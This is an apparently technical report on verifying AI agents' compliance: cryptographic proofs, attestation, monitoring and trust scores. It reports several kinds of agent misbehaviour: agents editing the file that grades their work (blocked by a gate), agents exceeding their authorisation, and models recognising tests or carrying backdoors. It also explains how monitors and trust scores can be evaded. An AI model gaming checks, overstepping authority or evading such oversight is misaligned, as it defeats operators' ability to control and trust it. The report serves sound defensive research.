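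The translation assumes ordinary numbers. Many proof systems use numbers that wrap round, so a sum of squares can be zero even when the numbers being squared are not. For example, 10² + 1² is 0 modulo 101. Software that compiles rules for such a system has to prevent this, perhaps by checking each part of an "and" separately. Gabbay chose the published version for clarity and expects practical compilers to use other encodings.

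To keep the values secret, the shop gives the insurer commitments to a and p. It then proves that it knows values that match the commitments and make the polynomial zero. General proof systems can do this for any polynomial, using techniques such as sumcheck. A rule this short needs only an older method. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) works through the basic step of that method with small numbers.

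The commitment to a is gᵃ × hʳ, where g and h are fixed public numbers and r is random. If a is 0, only hʳ is left, so the shop can prove that a is 0 by proving that it knows r. It can prove that p is 1 in the same way, after dividing the commitment to p by g. Suppose h is 2, the random number is 7, and the arithmetic wraps round at 23. The insurer then has 2⁷, which is 13, and the shop has to show that it knows the 7:

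1. The shop picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The insurer picks a random number, 5.
3. The shop works out 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 and sends 5, the remainder after dividing by 11. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.)
4. The insurer checks that 2⁵ equals 8 × 13⁵. Both come to 9.

The random 3 hides the 7 in the shop's answer. With realistic numbers, a shop that didn't know the secret could pass only by predicting the insurer's number. If it did, it could choose its answer first and work backwards to an opening message that fit.

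The proof of an "or" deliberately uses this loophole. The shop runs two exchanges at once, one for "a is 0" and one for "p is 1". Each has its own random number, and the two numbers must add up to the number the insurer picks. The shop can choose one number in advance and fake that exchange, but the insurer's pick then determines the other number. For an approved refund of 150 euros, the shop fakes the first exchange and answers the second honestly. The insurer can't tell which exchange was faked, so it learns that the rule holds but not the amount.

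Each of Gabbay's certificates contains the proof, the proposed action, and identifiers for the policy, the compiler and the proof system's settings. A server can check the certificate before acting. The certificate doesn't establish that the rule is right or that the compiler translated it correctly. If the compiler turned "or" into "and", a valid proof would show that the action followed the wrong rule. Gabbay hasn't yet published how much computation it takes to produce a proof.

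### Tying a proof to one request

The shop could try to reuse a valid proof for a different refund. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* sets out what the public part of a proof should contain to prevent this. The prototype includes only some of it:

| Public value | What it prevents | In the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identifier | Use by another agent | Yes |
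| Hash of the request | Use for another request | Yes, as a hash of the agent's whole plan |
| Hash of the context | Use under different circumstances | No |
| Policy identifier | Use under another version of the policy | No |
| Random number and time | Use a second time | Yes |

A proof can't show whether someone has used it before, so the server has to keep its own list of random numbers it has already accepted. A proof also can't show later events, which could matter if, for example, a customer's bank froze her account after the shop made the proof.

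The prototype took 352 milliseconds to produce a proof and 309 to check it. Both figures include starting the program, so they overstate the time spent on cryptography. The proof system also needs a one-off setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs.

As with a proof of inference, the shop's software could still send an amount other than the one in the proof. The payment server can prevent this for refunds by paying exactly the amount proved. The shop issues vouchers itself, so the payment company would need other evidence for those, such as an attested gateway.

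Gopalakrishna's gateway, from August 2026, is closer to practical use. In its test case, a trading agent tries to place a 7.35 million dollar order for a client. A risk agent must confirm that the order doesn't exceed 10 million dollars, but it doesn't need to know the exact amount.

The trading agent commits to the order amount. These commitments can be added and subtracted like the numbers inside them, so the gateway can compute a commitment to $10 million minus the amount. The agent then proves that both the amount and the remainder lie between 0 and about 4.3 billion cents. If the order were for $12.5 million, the remainder would be negative and wrap round to a huge number outside that range. The simplest way to prove that a number is in the range is to split it into 32 binary digits and prove that each is 0 or 1, using the same "or" method as above.

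A more compact method, Bulletproofs, produced a 608-byte proof in 6.2 milliseconds, and the proof took 1.0 millisecond to check. These figures are for a single range, and the cap requires two, so the full check probably takes about twice as long, which is still fast enough for almost any agent.

The gateway passed all eleven adversarial experiments and nineteen protocol checks. The experiments included attempts to alter a proof, reuse one for another order and register a looser limit. Only limits signed by a governance team are valid, because a hijacked agent would otherwise set itself a limit it could meet. Neither MCP nor Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, has a field for such proofs, so Gopalakrishna added one to both.

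### When the data are false

In the insurance example, the shop could commit to p = 1 for a refund that no human had looked at. The polynomial would be zero, so the proof would be valid. A proof about committed data doesn't show whether the data are true. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limitation than the computation that proving requires.

The most direct remedy is to have the person or system that knows the fact sign it. A human reviewer could sign each approval with her own key, and the shop would then have to prove it holds her signature for this refund. But the reviewer works for the shop, which may have issued her key. A signature from a bank or a courier is better evidence, because neither gains anything from a false refund.

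Gopalakrishna also describes a way to combine the proof with a TEE. A program in the TEE reads the value and commits to it, and the attestation contains a hash that covers the commitment. The proof depends on a hash of the attestation, so nobody can pair either one with a substitute. Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a mock authority in place of real hardware. Even on real hardware, the attestation would identify the program that read the value but would not show whether the value was genuine. The shop could connect the TEE to a fake database unless the program opens its own encrypted connection to a source it can authenticate.

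The fact a rule depends on is often on somebody else's website. Suppose a shop needs to prove that a courier's site lists Elena's parcel as returned. A screenshot is easy to fake, and so is a recording of the encrypted session. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, doesn't sign the data it carries. The shop and the courier's site share a secret key, which the shop could use to forge the courier's reply.

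*DECO* (2019) solves this without any change to the website. The shop and the payment company open the connection together, so neither has the whole key. The shop fetches the page with the company's help and commits to the encrypted reply. The shop can then prove that the status is "returned" without revealing Elena's address. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a version in which the agent records the session and holds the keys itself. That isn't enough on its own, because an agent with the keys could have invented the reply.

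A third party can take the payment company's place. In *VET Your Agent*, a notary helps run the session and signs a commitment to the transcript without seeing its contents. But TLSNotary (2026), an open-source project for such proofs, points out that only someone who took part can be certain the session was genuine. Everyone else has to trust that the notary didn't help fake it. The payment company should therefore take part itself or choose the notary.

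TLSNotary also has a faster mode, which its *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares with the original. In this mode, the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the shop and the website. TLSNotary acknowledges that an attacker who controls the network between the relay and the website could redirect the connection to a fake server. Neither mode suits every agent. According to *TrustedARI* (2026), existing methods work badly when an agent uses a routing service that builds requests for it. Either the router has to see private text, or somebody has to prove facts about the entire exchange, which is very resource-intensive.

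A TEE can also fetch the page. *πCreds* (2026) does this so that one attestation can cover both the data and a model's conclusions from them. Some companies already use cryptographic web proofs in production. PSE, which develops TLSNotary, planned a production-ready release for the second half of 2026.

Web proofs are probably the best option when the site belongs to someone independent and doesn't sign its data. They are useless if the shop runs the site. They also prove only what the site displayed, so if Elena had sent back a box of old newspapers, the courier would still have listed her parcel as returned.

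### When a receipt is enough

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* argues for a much simpler method. In its NabaOS system, the software that runs an agent's tools writes a receipt for every call and signs it with a secret key that the language model can't access. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, and facts such as the number of results. If an email search finds three messages and the model tells the user there are five, the software can detect the mismatch. If the model invents a search, there is no receipt for it.

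The test used 1,800 made-up responses in four languages, 1,200 of them with planted errors:

| Method | Errors caught | Clean responses wrongly flagged | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model twice and compare | 45% | 12% | 3 to 5 seconds |
| Trained classifier | 68% | 10% | 50 ms |
| Receipts | 91% | 4% | 12 ms |

The 91 per cent looks slightly too high. The test contained equal numbers of six kinds of error, and the detection rates for them average 87 per cent, ranging from 78.4 per cent for invented sources to 94.2 per cent for invented tool calls. Many of the planted errors contradicted a field in a receipt, so real mistakes may be harder to catch. Still, receipts did much better than the alternatives and added almost no delay.

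The paper's objection that zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation applies to proofs of a whole model, but not to Gopalakrishna's proofs about a single number. Its other objection, that a valid proof can accompany a false claim, is right, but receipts have a similar weakness because a receipt is valid even if the tool returned wrong data.

The bigger problem for the payment company is that NabaOS uses the same secret key to create and check receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. Such receipts work well when the person relying on them controls the software that writes them. The shop and Maria's firm could each use them to catch their own agent's mistakes. For receipts shared between companies, the tool's owner would have to sign with its own private key.

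If the payment company is allowed to see the order, a signed receipt is usually enough, because the company can apply the rule itself. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the extra complexity when the rule depends on data that the shop has good reason to hide. (The word "proof" can be misleading here. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), it means a certificate with stored evidence that a reviewer can replay, which is closer to a receipt.)

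### Carrying the history forward

An agent that sends 200 requests in a minute can attach a valid proof to each one and still break the limit of 60, because each proof covers only one request. Each of Elena's four payments of 29 euros would also have passed on its own.

To enforce such rules, each proof has to carry the running state forward. For the 500-euro daily cap, the state is a commitment to the total so far. With each new refund, the shop proves three things:

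1. The previous commitment contains some total T.
2. T plus the new refund is at most 500 euros.
3. The new commitment contains T plus the new refund.

The next proof starts from the new commitment. The payment company sees each refund it pays but not the total, which may include refunds through its competitor. A request limit needs a longer state. To prove that it never makes more than 60 requests in any minute, the agent must carry forward the times of its last 60 requests and show with each new request that the oldest was at least a minute ago.

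Gabbay gives a small example of such a chain. To certify that 2² = 4, the prover supplies a table with entries for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4. Each entry after the first points to the one it builds on. A table with only the last entry fails, even though that entry is correct.

The shop could still cheat by continuing from the same state twice. If the total is 400 euros, the shop can prove to one payment company that another 90 euros fits under the cap, and to the other that another 95 does. Both proofs are valid, but the real total is 585. A single payment server can prevent this by remembering the latest commitment and refusing any proof that starts from an older one. Two companies would need a shared record of the latest commitment. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid the problem within one contract by keeping the relevant history in the Airlock's state and running one call at a time.

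A long chain also takes time to check from the beginning. With recursive proofs, each new proof includes a check of the one before, so a server only has to check the latest. *Binding Agent ID* uses this method for an agent's record. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* suggests it for delegation, where each agent would prove that its permissions are no wider than those of the agent before it. The paper's prototype doesn't include this.

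Recursion can't add an action that the agent took without a proof, such as a voucher that nobody checked.

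## Verifying behaviour over time

Even an unbroken chain of proofs covers only the period up to its latest proof. If the shop's newest proof dates from 10.00 and the agent requests a refund at 10.07, the payment company has to decide whether seven-minute-old evidence is good enough. Continuous attestation aims to keep the evidence current, but designers use "continuous" for schedules that protect the company to very different degrees.

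### What "continuous" can mean

| When evidence arrives | When the payment company can find a breach | Can it refuse the action? |
|---|---|---|
| At intervals | Up to one interval later, plus checking time | No |
| After every action | As soon as it has checked that action | No, but it can refuse the next one |
| Before every action | Before the breach happens | Yes |

A single check before the agent starts, as in ATI, isn't continuous in any of these senses if the agent then works for hours.

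Reports at intervals also differ in what they cover. A snapshot describes the agent's software at one instant and can miss what happens between reports. A running record, if complete, covers every action since the last report. Checking a rule about conduct, such as the request limit, requires a running record.

Requiring evidence before every action works for refunds, but vouchers and emails don't pass through the payment company, so a component on the shop's side has to check those first. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes such a design. It issues a certificate for an action only if several conditions hold at run time, such as the agent's contract being current and the action having gone through a gateway. Only the component that carries out approved actions holds the credentials for outside systems, so the agent can't use those systems any other way.

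### Fresh signatures on old facts

Evidence is fresh if it still reflects the system's latest state. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, an overview of attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, notes that the state can always change immediately after the system produces the evidence. So a server can only decide how much delay to accept, and it has three common ways to measure that delay.

A signed timestamp is the simplest way to show that evidence is recent, but it needs a clock that the shop can't set, and many TEEs have no trusted clock. A random challenge doesn't need a shared clock. Alternatively, a distributor can regularly send everyone the same new marker, which the agent's machine must include in its evidence. The payment company then doesn't have to track a separate challenge for every agent, but an attacker who delays the markers can make old evidence look new.

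A fresh challenge shows that a signature is recent, but the signed data may be older. If the shop's software adds up the day's refunds at 10.00 and signs the total with a fresh challenge at 10.05, the total is already five minutes old. The company therefore has to check the age of the evidence when it pays a refund as well as when the agent connects. If it accepts evidence for 300 seconds, as PTV recommends, evidence from 10.00 is recent enough for a connection at 10.04 but too old for a refund over the same connection at 10.07.

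Verification software can also omit the freshness check. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) tested Project Veraison, an open-source verifier built on the IETF's architecture. Its scheme for one type of security-chip report checked the signature and the measurements but never compared the challenge in the report with the one the verifier had sent, so it accepted an old report. The verifier's answer still contained a challenge, which made the fault easy to overlook. Sokolov found the same omission in the code of a second scheme, but the schemes for three other platforms enforced freshness.

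A one-line patch and an extra policy rule fixed the tested scheme. The verifier then accepted the same report in its own session and rejected it when Sokolov replayed it in another. Sokolov used an emulated security chip, but this hardly weakens the finding, because the fault was in the verifier. The payment company could look for such faults by sending its verifier an old report.

### The gap between checking and acting

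Programmers call the delay between a check and the action that relies on it the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, studied it in small devices such as electricity sensors. Malware can infect a device, falsify its readings and erase itself before the next attestation. It can do this without the attestation schedule if it detects the request arriving.

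*ERASMUS* (2017), a design in which devices measure themselves, distinguishes the time between measurements from the time between the verifier's visits to collect them. Suppose the shop replaces its refund checker with a dishonest version for six minutes. If the machine measures its software on the hour, the shop can make the swap between measurements. One measurement at a random moment in each hour would catch the swap about 10 per cent of the time. Collecting the measurements every minute would let the verifier learn of a detected swap sooner, but wouldn't make detection more likely.

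De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues' solution, RATA, uses a small piece of trusted hardware to record when the device's program last changed. The next attestation includes that time, so the verifier knows how long the current program has been in place. RATA is for devices with a few kilobytes of memory, but trusted software could keep a similar record for an agent's prompt and tools. That record would reveal the six-minute swap no matter how rarely the payment company requested an attestation, but it wouldn't reveal a prompt injection, which can take over an agent without changing its software.

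Agents can also leave a gap between checking something and acting on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied agents that check a file or data and act on it after it has changed. The refund agent might confirm at 10.00 that nobody has refunded an order, write to the customer, and pay her at 10.02. If a human colleague refunded the order at 10.01, she gets her money twice. The trace would still show a successful check before the agent's refund, so the agent kept its rule.

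Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark of 66 tasks and tried three defences together: rewriting prompts, monitoring the data for changes, and combining the check and the action in one tool. These reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12 to 8 per cent. For refunds, the payment server can do better by checking the proof, looking up earlier refunds for the order and making the payment in a single transaction, so that nothing changes in between.

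### A monitor that reports every second

*Attestation is All You Need* describes AEGIS (unrelated to Nian and colleagues' Aegis), a working system that monitors agents on the shared computing clusters where scientists run large calculations. Its developers call this behavioural attestation. The agents have their users' permissions, so an attacker who hijacks one doesn't need to steal any other permissions.

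Before an agent starts, it gets a signed profile of permitted behaviour. The profile lists the files the agent may read, the hosts it may contact and the tools it may run, along with limits on data, memory and running time. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive one from the task description. AEGIS ties the profile to the job number so that an attacker can't substitute a looser profile.

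A monitor on each machine then watches the agent's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, connect to a host or start another program. This gives AEGIS a record that doesn't depend on what the agent reports. Every second, the monitor signs a report containing the agent's file accesses, its data totals and a hash of its process state.

A central verifier compares the reports with the profiles. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

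The developers ran four classes of attack on a real machine, three times each. AEGIS detected all four classes in every trial, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The delay depended almost entirely on the reporting schedule:

| Time between reports | Median delay | Verifier's processor use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 50 milliseconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 500 milliseconds | 0.039% |
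| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

The delay is half the reporting interval because the developers launched each attack halfway through it. An attack that began just after a report would go undetected for nearly the whole interval. In the tests with one-second reports, the agents had sent a median of 50 to 519 bytes by the time AEGIS detected them, depending on the attack. That is very little data, but 519 bytes could hold 15 international bank account numbers. Over a 100-megabit connection, an agent could send about 6 megabytes in half a second. AEGIS limits the damage from a breach but, as its developers acknowledge, doesn't prevent the first step.

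The monitoring takes more computing than the verification. In stress tests that only opened or read files, the monitor slowed the work by 24 to 28 per cent. In simulations of mixed work, the overhead was 1.1 per cent with 10 agents and 4 per cent with 500.

The developers also simulated the attacks to compare AEGIS with other defences. A network filter, a file audit and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four, and software that analysed each agent separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but one of them only by using a list of known attack patterns, a feature that is off by default. Removing any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through. The suite therefore had one attack for each check, which is a sensible way to confirm that the checks work but a poor guide to how well AEGIS would catch attacks its developers hadn't planned for.

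AEGIS is much better suited to a computing centre than to the payment company, because the centre controls the machines, installs the monitor, runs the verifier and can stop a job. AEGIS assumes that the core of the operating system, the monitor and the job scheduler are trustworthy, so it defends against an attacker who has hijacked the agent but not the machine. The shop has administrator rights on its own server, so it could install an altered monitor that leaves out one host and still signs a report every second.

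If the shop ran AEGIS, it could learn a lot about its own agent, but the payment company would have to trust the shop to report the results accurately. The payment company would not need that trust if an independent cloud provider ran the monitor and the verifier, or if an attested TEE contained the agent, the monitor and their operating system.

On Maria's computer, AEGIS would probably have flagged the unlisted address within a second, though perhaps after the first bank details had been sent. It would have had more trouble with a message to a permitted host, because system calls show how much encrypted data an agent sends but not what it contains. The developers concede that the guarantee is limited by the quality of the profile.

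### What a run of clean checks shows

When checking every action would take too much work, the payment company can check a random sample. Suppose a fraction ε of the agent's actions break the rule. A randomly chosen action is clean with probability 1 − ε, so n independent checks are all clean with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the agent breaks the rule in 10 per cent of its actions, 20 checks will all be clean about 12 per cent of the time. To draw a conclusion about ε, the company picks an error level α, such as 5 per cent, and rules out every breach rate that would produce n clean checks less often than that. The remaining rates satisfy

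ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 5 per cent, the formula gives these limits:

| Clean checks | Highest breach rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 42 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The 3 per cent limit means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 100 checks. It doesn't mean that this agent has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit.

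Three per cent is a lot for a busy agent. At 60 requests a minute, the refund agent makes 86,400 requests a day, so 100 clean checks are compatible with about 2,500 breaches a day. If only one request that day were a breach, the company would have to check 82,080 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, so sampling would save little work compared with checking every request.

The formula also assumes that a check detects every breach it examines. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes (1 − α^(1/n)) / d. Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of unsafe examples in Jin and colleagues' test. If it caught the same share of breaches in the shop's messages, 100 clean verdicts would give a limit of 5.5 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

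Zhou's Bounded Divergence Theorem has the same form. Its checks are replays of a model's answers, and ε is the share of prompts on which a substitute model would fail a replay. At an error level of 1 per cent, 200 clean replays give an upper limit on ε of 2.3 per cent. Zhou calls this a safety certificate, which is too generous, because the theorem only limits how often a model departs from the declared one, and the declared model may itself break the rule.

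The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, and an attacker can choose different ones. For example, a substitute model might misbehave only when a customer types a particular phrase. Random checks would almost never include that phrase, but the attacker could use it repeatedly. Zhou's experiments are more encouraging. In 357 test configurations with backdoored versions of three small open models, replay checks detected the substitution at least 90 per cent of the time, because planting the backdoor had also changed the models' ordinary answers. A more careful attacker might avoid changing those answers.

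AEGIS's developers simulated 42 harmless actions and got no alerts, which by the same formula puts the false-alarm rate at no more than about 7 per cent. That limit is doubtful because the actions weren't independent. They came from six workflows the developers chose, and actions in the same workflow shared a task and a profile. The simulation was also deterministic, so running it again would add no information. If each workflow counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 39 per cent of workflows. Likewise, three detections in three trials are consistent with a miss rate of up to 63 per cent for that class of attack.

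Failures often cluster in particular tasks. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents stay within their authorised boundaries during multi-step tasks, running each task four times. In tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in an average of about 83 to 86 per cent of runs. If oversteps were rare and random, the figure would be close to 25 per cent. The payment company would therefore learn much more from checking 100 different refund cases than from running ten cases ten times each.

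### When clean checks mislead

The payment company should choose which actions to check after the shop can no longer edit the record. If the shop knows the choice in advance, a clean sample is not evidence that the agent's other actions were clean. The shop publishes the Merkle root of the day's log, the company draws random entry numbers, and the shop reveals those entries with inclusion proofs. The sample still can't include an action that the agent never logged.

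Checks from different days can also be pooled only if the agent has stayed the same. If the shop's model changes after 60 of the 100 checks, only the last 40 apply to the new model, and the limit rises from 3 to about 7 per cent. The shop may not know about the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that providers update models without changing their names. It cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

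A change in behaviour can also stay hidden until someone alters a setting. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, it behaved worse as the harmful share grew. An operator who turned reasoning off to save money could bring out a fault that earlier checks had missed.

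Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so commercial agents may not drift in the same way. But the result is a good reason to restart the count of clean checks whenever the reasoning setting changes. Before looking for drift, Kaplan also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. The baseline comparison in O'Reilly's essay would need the same step, or a company might cut off an agent because of chance variation.

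Another weakness of tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns. All six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) internally distinguished test prompts from real ones. Sampling the agent's real work afterwards largely avoids this problem, because there is no separate test to recognise.

If the company checks every action in a complete trace, it can judge the period the trace covers without these assumptions, but it still needs them to predict the agent's future behaviour from that record.

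### Behavioural trust scores

Some proposals reduce an agent's record to a single number. Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, an internet-draft that expired on 6 October, uses a score from 0 to 1 that decays unless new evidence arrives. Independent services scan samples of the agent's text and rate it for loss of coherence, made-up content and "alignment friction". The draft leaves it to each service to decide how to measure these. Each server takes the highest of the three ratings, M, and updates its own score for the agent, T. With the default settings:

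1. The server multiplies T by e^(−0.001t), where t is the number of seconds since the last update.
2. If M is 0.3 or more, it multiplies the result by 1 − 0.4M and resets the run of clean scans.
3. If M is below 0.3, it adds up to 0.05, depending on the length of the run and the weight of the scan.

A score of at least 0.7 makes an established agent "trusted", and a score below 0.4 puts it in quarantine.

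Suppose the refund agent has a score of 0.80, and a scan two minutes later gives M = 0.5. The decay takes the score to 0.71 and the penalty takes it to 0.57, so the agent becomes "suspect". Under these settings, missed scans can lower the score more than bad behaviour. The score halves about every 11.5 minutes, so 12 minutes without a scan would put the agent in quarantine, while even the worst possible result from the two-minute scan would leave it at 0.43, just above quarantine.

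They also penalise honest agents. An agent with one clean scan a minute can sustain a score of at most 0.86. The maximum falls to 0.44 with one every two minutes and 0.19 with one every five, although the draft doesn't count a five-minute gap as a missed scan. An agent would have to use several scanning services at once to make up the difference.

A more serious problem is that the agent submits the text for scanning, so it can submit only its best conversations. Pelto requires some computation for each scan and rejects very repetitive text, which makes it harder to flood the services with junk, but neither measure prevents this selection. Pelto also acknowledges that an agent could pass the entry test with one model and then work with another.

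*OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026), a July draft, calculates a score from nine weighted factors. Successful identity checks count for 25 per cent, while uptime, completed actions and security alerts count for 15 per cent each. Compliance and isolation from other software count for 10 per cent each, the agent's history for 5 per cent, behavioural drift for 3 per cent and user feedback for 2 per cent.

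An agent that got zero for compliance and drift but full marks for everything else would score 0.87. That is enough for the top level, which makes an agent eligible for operations such as financial access. Separate penalties for violations would lower the score, but an agent with a perfect score that attempted a forbidden financial action would lose only 20 per cent, leaving it at 0.8, where the top level begins.

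The two drafts also treat missing evidence differently. In NBTP, missing evidence lowers the score. OpenA2A drops a factor with no data and shifts its weight to the other factors, but counts a factor with a little data at less than its full weight. As written, this means that favourable evidence can lower a score. An agent with full marks elsewhere and no compliance data scores 1.0, but the score falls to 0.91 if a small amount of favourable compliance data arrives with a confidence of 0.1.

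OpenA2A has no formula for how scores decay over time. A sample credential in the draft is valid for 24 hours, so a server that relied on it offline could accept a score issued before a breach.

Neither score is evidence of compliance. A score of 0.82 doesn't refer to any particular rule or period, so no trace could prove it wrong. It is a forecast, which researchers could test by following a thousand agents with similar scores and counting how many broke a rule in the following week. Neither draft includes such data. Pelto calls the result a risk indicator, not a verdict, and the draft forbids servers to refuse service on the score alone without a validated baseline.

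A single score can also hide important changes in behaviour. In a preliminary run, Kaplan saw clear shifts in two of seven kinds of behaviour while the overall score stayed the same. A score that gives drift a weight of 3 per cent would be even less sensitive to such shifts.

The payment company could still use a score to decide how closely to check an agent. It might sample one refund in a hundred from an agent with a good score and require a proof before every refund from an agent with a bad one. But the shop could escape a bad score by registering its agent under a new key. In NBTP, the new key would start with a score of 0.5, well above the quarantine threshold.

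## Who is bound by the commitment and what follows a breach

The shop's refund agent could sign the five rules with its own key. If it then broke a rule, the payment company would have a genuine signature from an agent that owns nothing and that the shop can delete.

### Whose promise it is

On an ordinary server, the shop can copy the agent's key and sign whatever it likes. It can also add a line to the prompt telling the agent to ignore the host list, or give the key to a different model. The agent can't prevent any of this, so its signature binds the shop, just as a rubber stamp binds the company that owns it.

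Operators have abused their control over agents. *VET Your Agent* cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to advertise crypto tokens.

The company that trained the model can make its own commitments, such as keeping a named version unchanged for a year, but it does not control the host list.

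### Taking control away from the host

As with the refund checker, software in a TEE can hold a key that the shop can't read, and can use it to sign only what follows the rules. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) generalises this idea. It treats whoever runs the machine (the host) as an attacker who may swap the model, alter its inputs or invent its outputs.

VET defines an agent by its Agent Identity Document, which lists the model, every tool, and the method and keys for checking each one's outputs. The document's hash is the agent's ID, so replacing the model, or the code that builds requests to it, changes the ID. Each output comes with evidence for the steps that led to it. If every listed method is sound, so is the whole chain, but only against attackers that all the methods can withstand.

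The team built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that attaches such evidence to each decision. It fetches public market data through a relay in a TEE and gets its decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 over a connection that a notary helps run. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with the notary and 4.2 with a TEE relay. The team still chose the notary for the connection to the model, because a relay would handle the agent's private prompts and access keys in readable form.

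The notary's delay grows over a conversation:

| Model | Direct call | TEE relay | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

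The paper describes the notary's calls as typically taking less than three times as long as direct ones. By the 32nd message, calls to four of the five models take longer than that, because each request repeats the whole conversation so far. Summarising older messages would reduce the delay.

The host still has considerable power. It can run the agent several times and show only the answer it likes, withhold answers, or present an old proof, since VET has no freshness check. The verifier must also trust the notary and the companies that serve the model and the data. The team therefore claims only to authenticate outputs, and full independence of an agent from its host remains a goal.

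These tools bind the shop more tightly, because it can't pass off its own decision as the agent's. But the shop still wrote the identity document and can publish another one at any time. A program in a TEE could hold money that it would lose after a breach. That loss would matter to whoever had put up the money, but it would deter the program only if the prospect of losing money changed its behaviour.

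### Tying a person to a program

*Binding Agent ID* holds that every agent needs a responsible human or organisation behind it, because AI has no legal standing and the law attributes an agent's acts to the party it represents. The proposed agent identifier combines hashes of the agent's program and configuration with the user's ID. Users get an ID only after proving they are real people, though they don't have to reveal their names publicly. A blockchain records the link between user and agent.

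When the agent deals with a server, its software proves that the operator's face matches the registered one, that the configuration matches the blockchain record, and that the registered program handled each turn of the conversation. On a machine with an Apple M1 chip, proving the face match took 15 seconds, the configuration match 31 seconds, and each turn about 38 to 40 seconds. After three turns, checking the proof took 93 milliseconds.

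According to an appendix, the proof's size stays constant, but in the tests it grew by about 250 kilobytes at each step, reaching 1.2 megabytes after three turns. At that rate, a 50-turn job would take more than half an hour to prove, and the proof would be about 13 megabytes.

The face check is also weaker than it sounds. Ordinary software turns the camera image into 128 numbers, and the proof covers only the comparison between these numbers and the stored ones. Someone with a copy of the stored numbers could submit them in place of the numbers from a new image and get a perfect match.

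A program's hash is an awkward basis for an identity. A one-line bug fix changes the hash, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Zhou's coding agent, however, could have kept the same hash when it added a web browser after certification, because the browser was a separate tool.

### Which commitments survive an update

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, argue that an identity based on a program or its weights is lost at the first update after deployment. They base identity on what the agent may do instead. The operator writes a document stating the agent's task, its forbidden actions and the limit of its authority, and the document's hash becomes the agent's identity. The model's weights, memory, skills and tool versions stay outside the hash, so they can change without changing the identity.

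Every action goes through a gate that works out the action's effect and compares it with the limit. The agent may tighten its own limits, but widening them requires the operator's signature and changes the hash. The gate checks effects rather than names because an agent could label an edit "update value" while overwriting the file that grades its work. The gate also has to account for combinations of actions. Reading a password and sending a message might each be allowed, so the gate treats sending the password as a separate effect.

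Qin and colleagues prove that the probability of the agent ever exceeding its authority is at most

δ_A + δ_impl + δ_hash

These terms are the chances that the gate misjudges an action, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone defeats the hash or signature. None of them depends on what the agent has learned, as long as the agent can't alter the gate or the document, so the shop could fine-tune its model every night without weakening the guarantee. The hard part is building a gate that rarely misjudges actions, and the team acknowledges that no perfect gate exists for arbitrary programs.

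In one experiment, two small open models had to fix faulty code while the system kept reporting that their work was failing. In all 12 runs of the hardest task, each model tried to edit the file that graded its work, and the gate blocked every attempt.

The team also tried 32 ways of getting a forbidden action past four versions of the gate. A list of forbidden names let 75 per cent through, while a version that followed each file the program actually opened let none through. This is encouraging, but the 32 ways were only eight tricks repeated on four kinds of target, with the same results each time. The monitor also doesn't yet cover separate programs that the agent starts.

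Testing the agent's behaviour is a poor way to find out whether someone has replaced its model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to all 24 of the team's multiple-choice questions, so the test would not have detected a swap between them.

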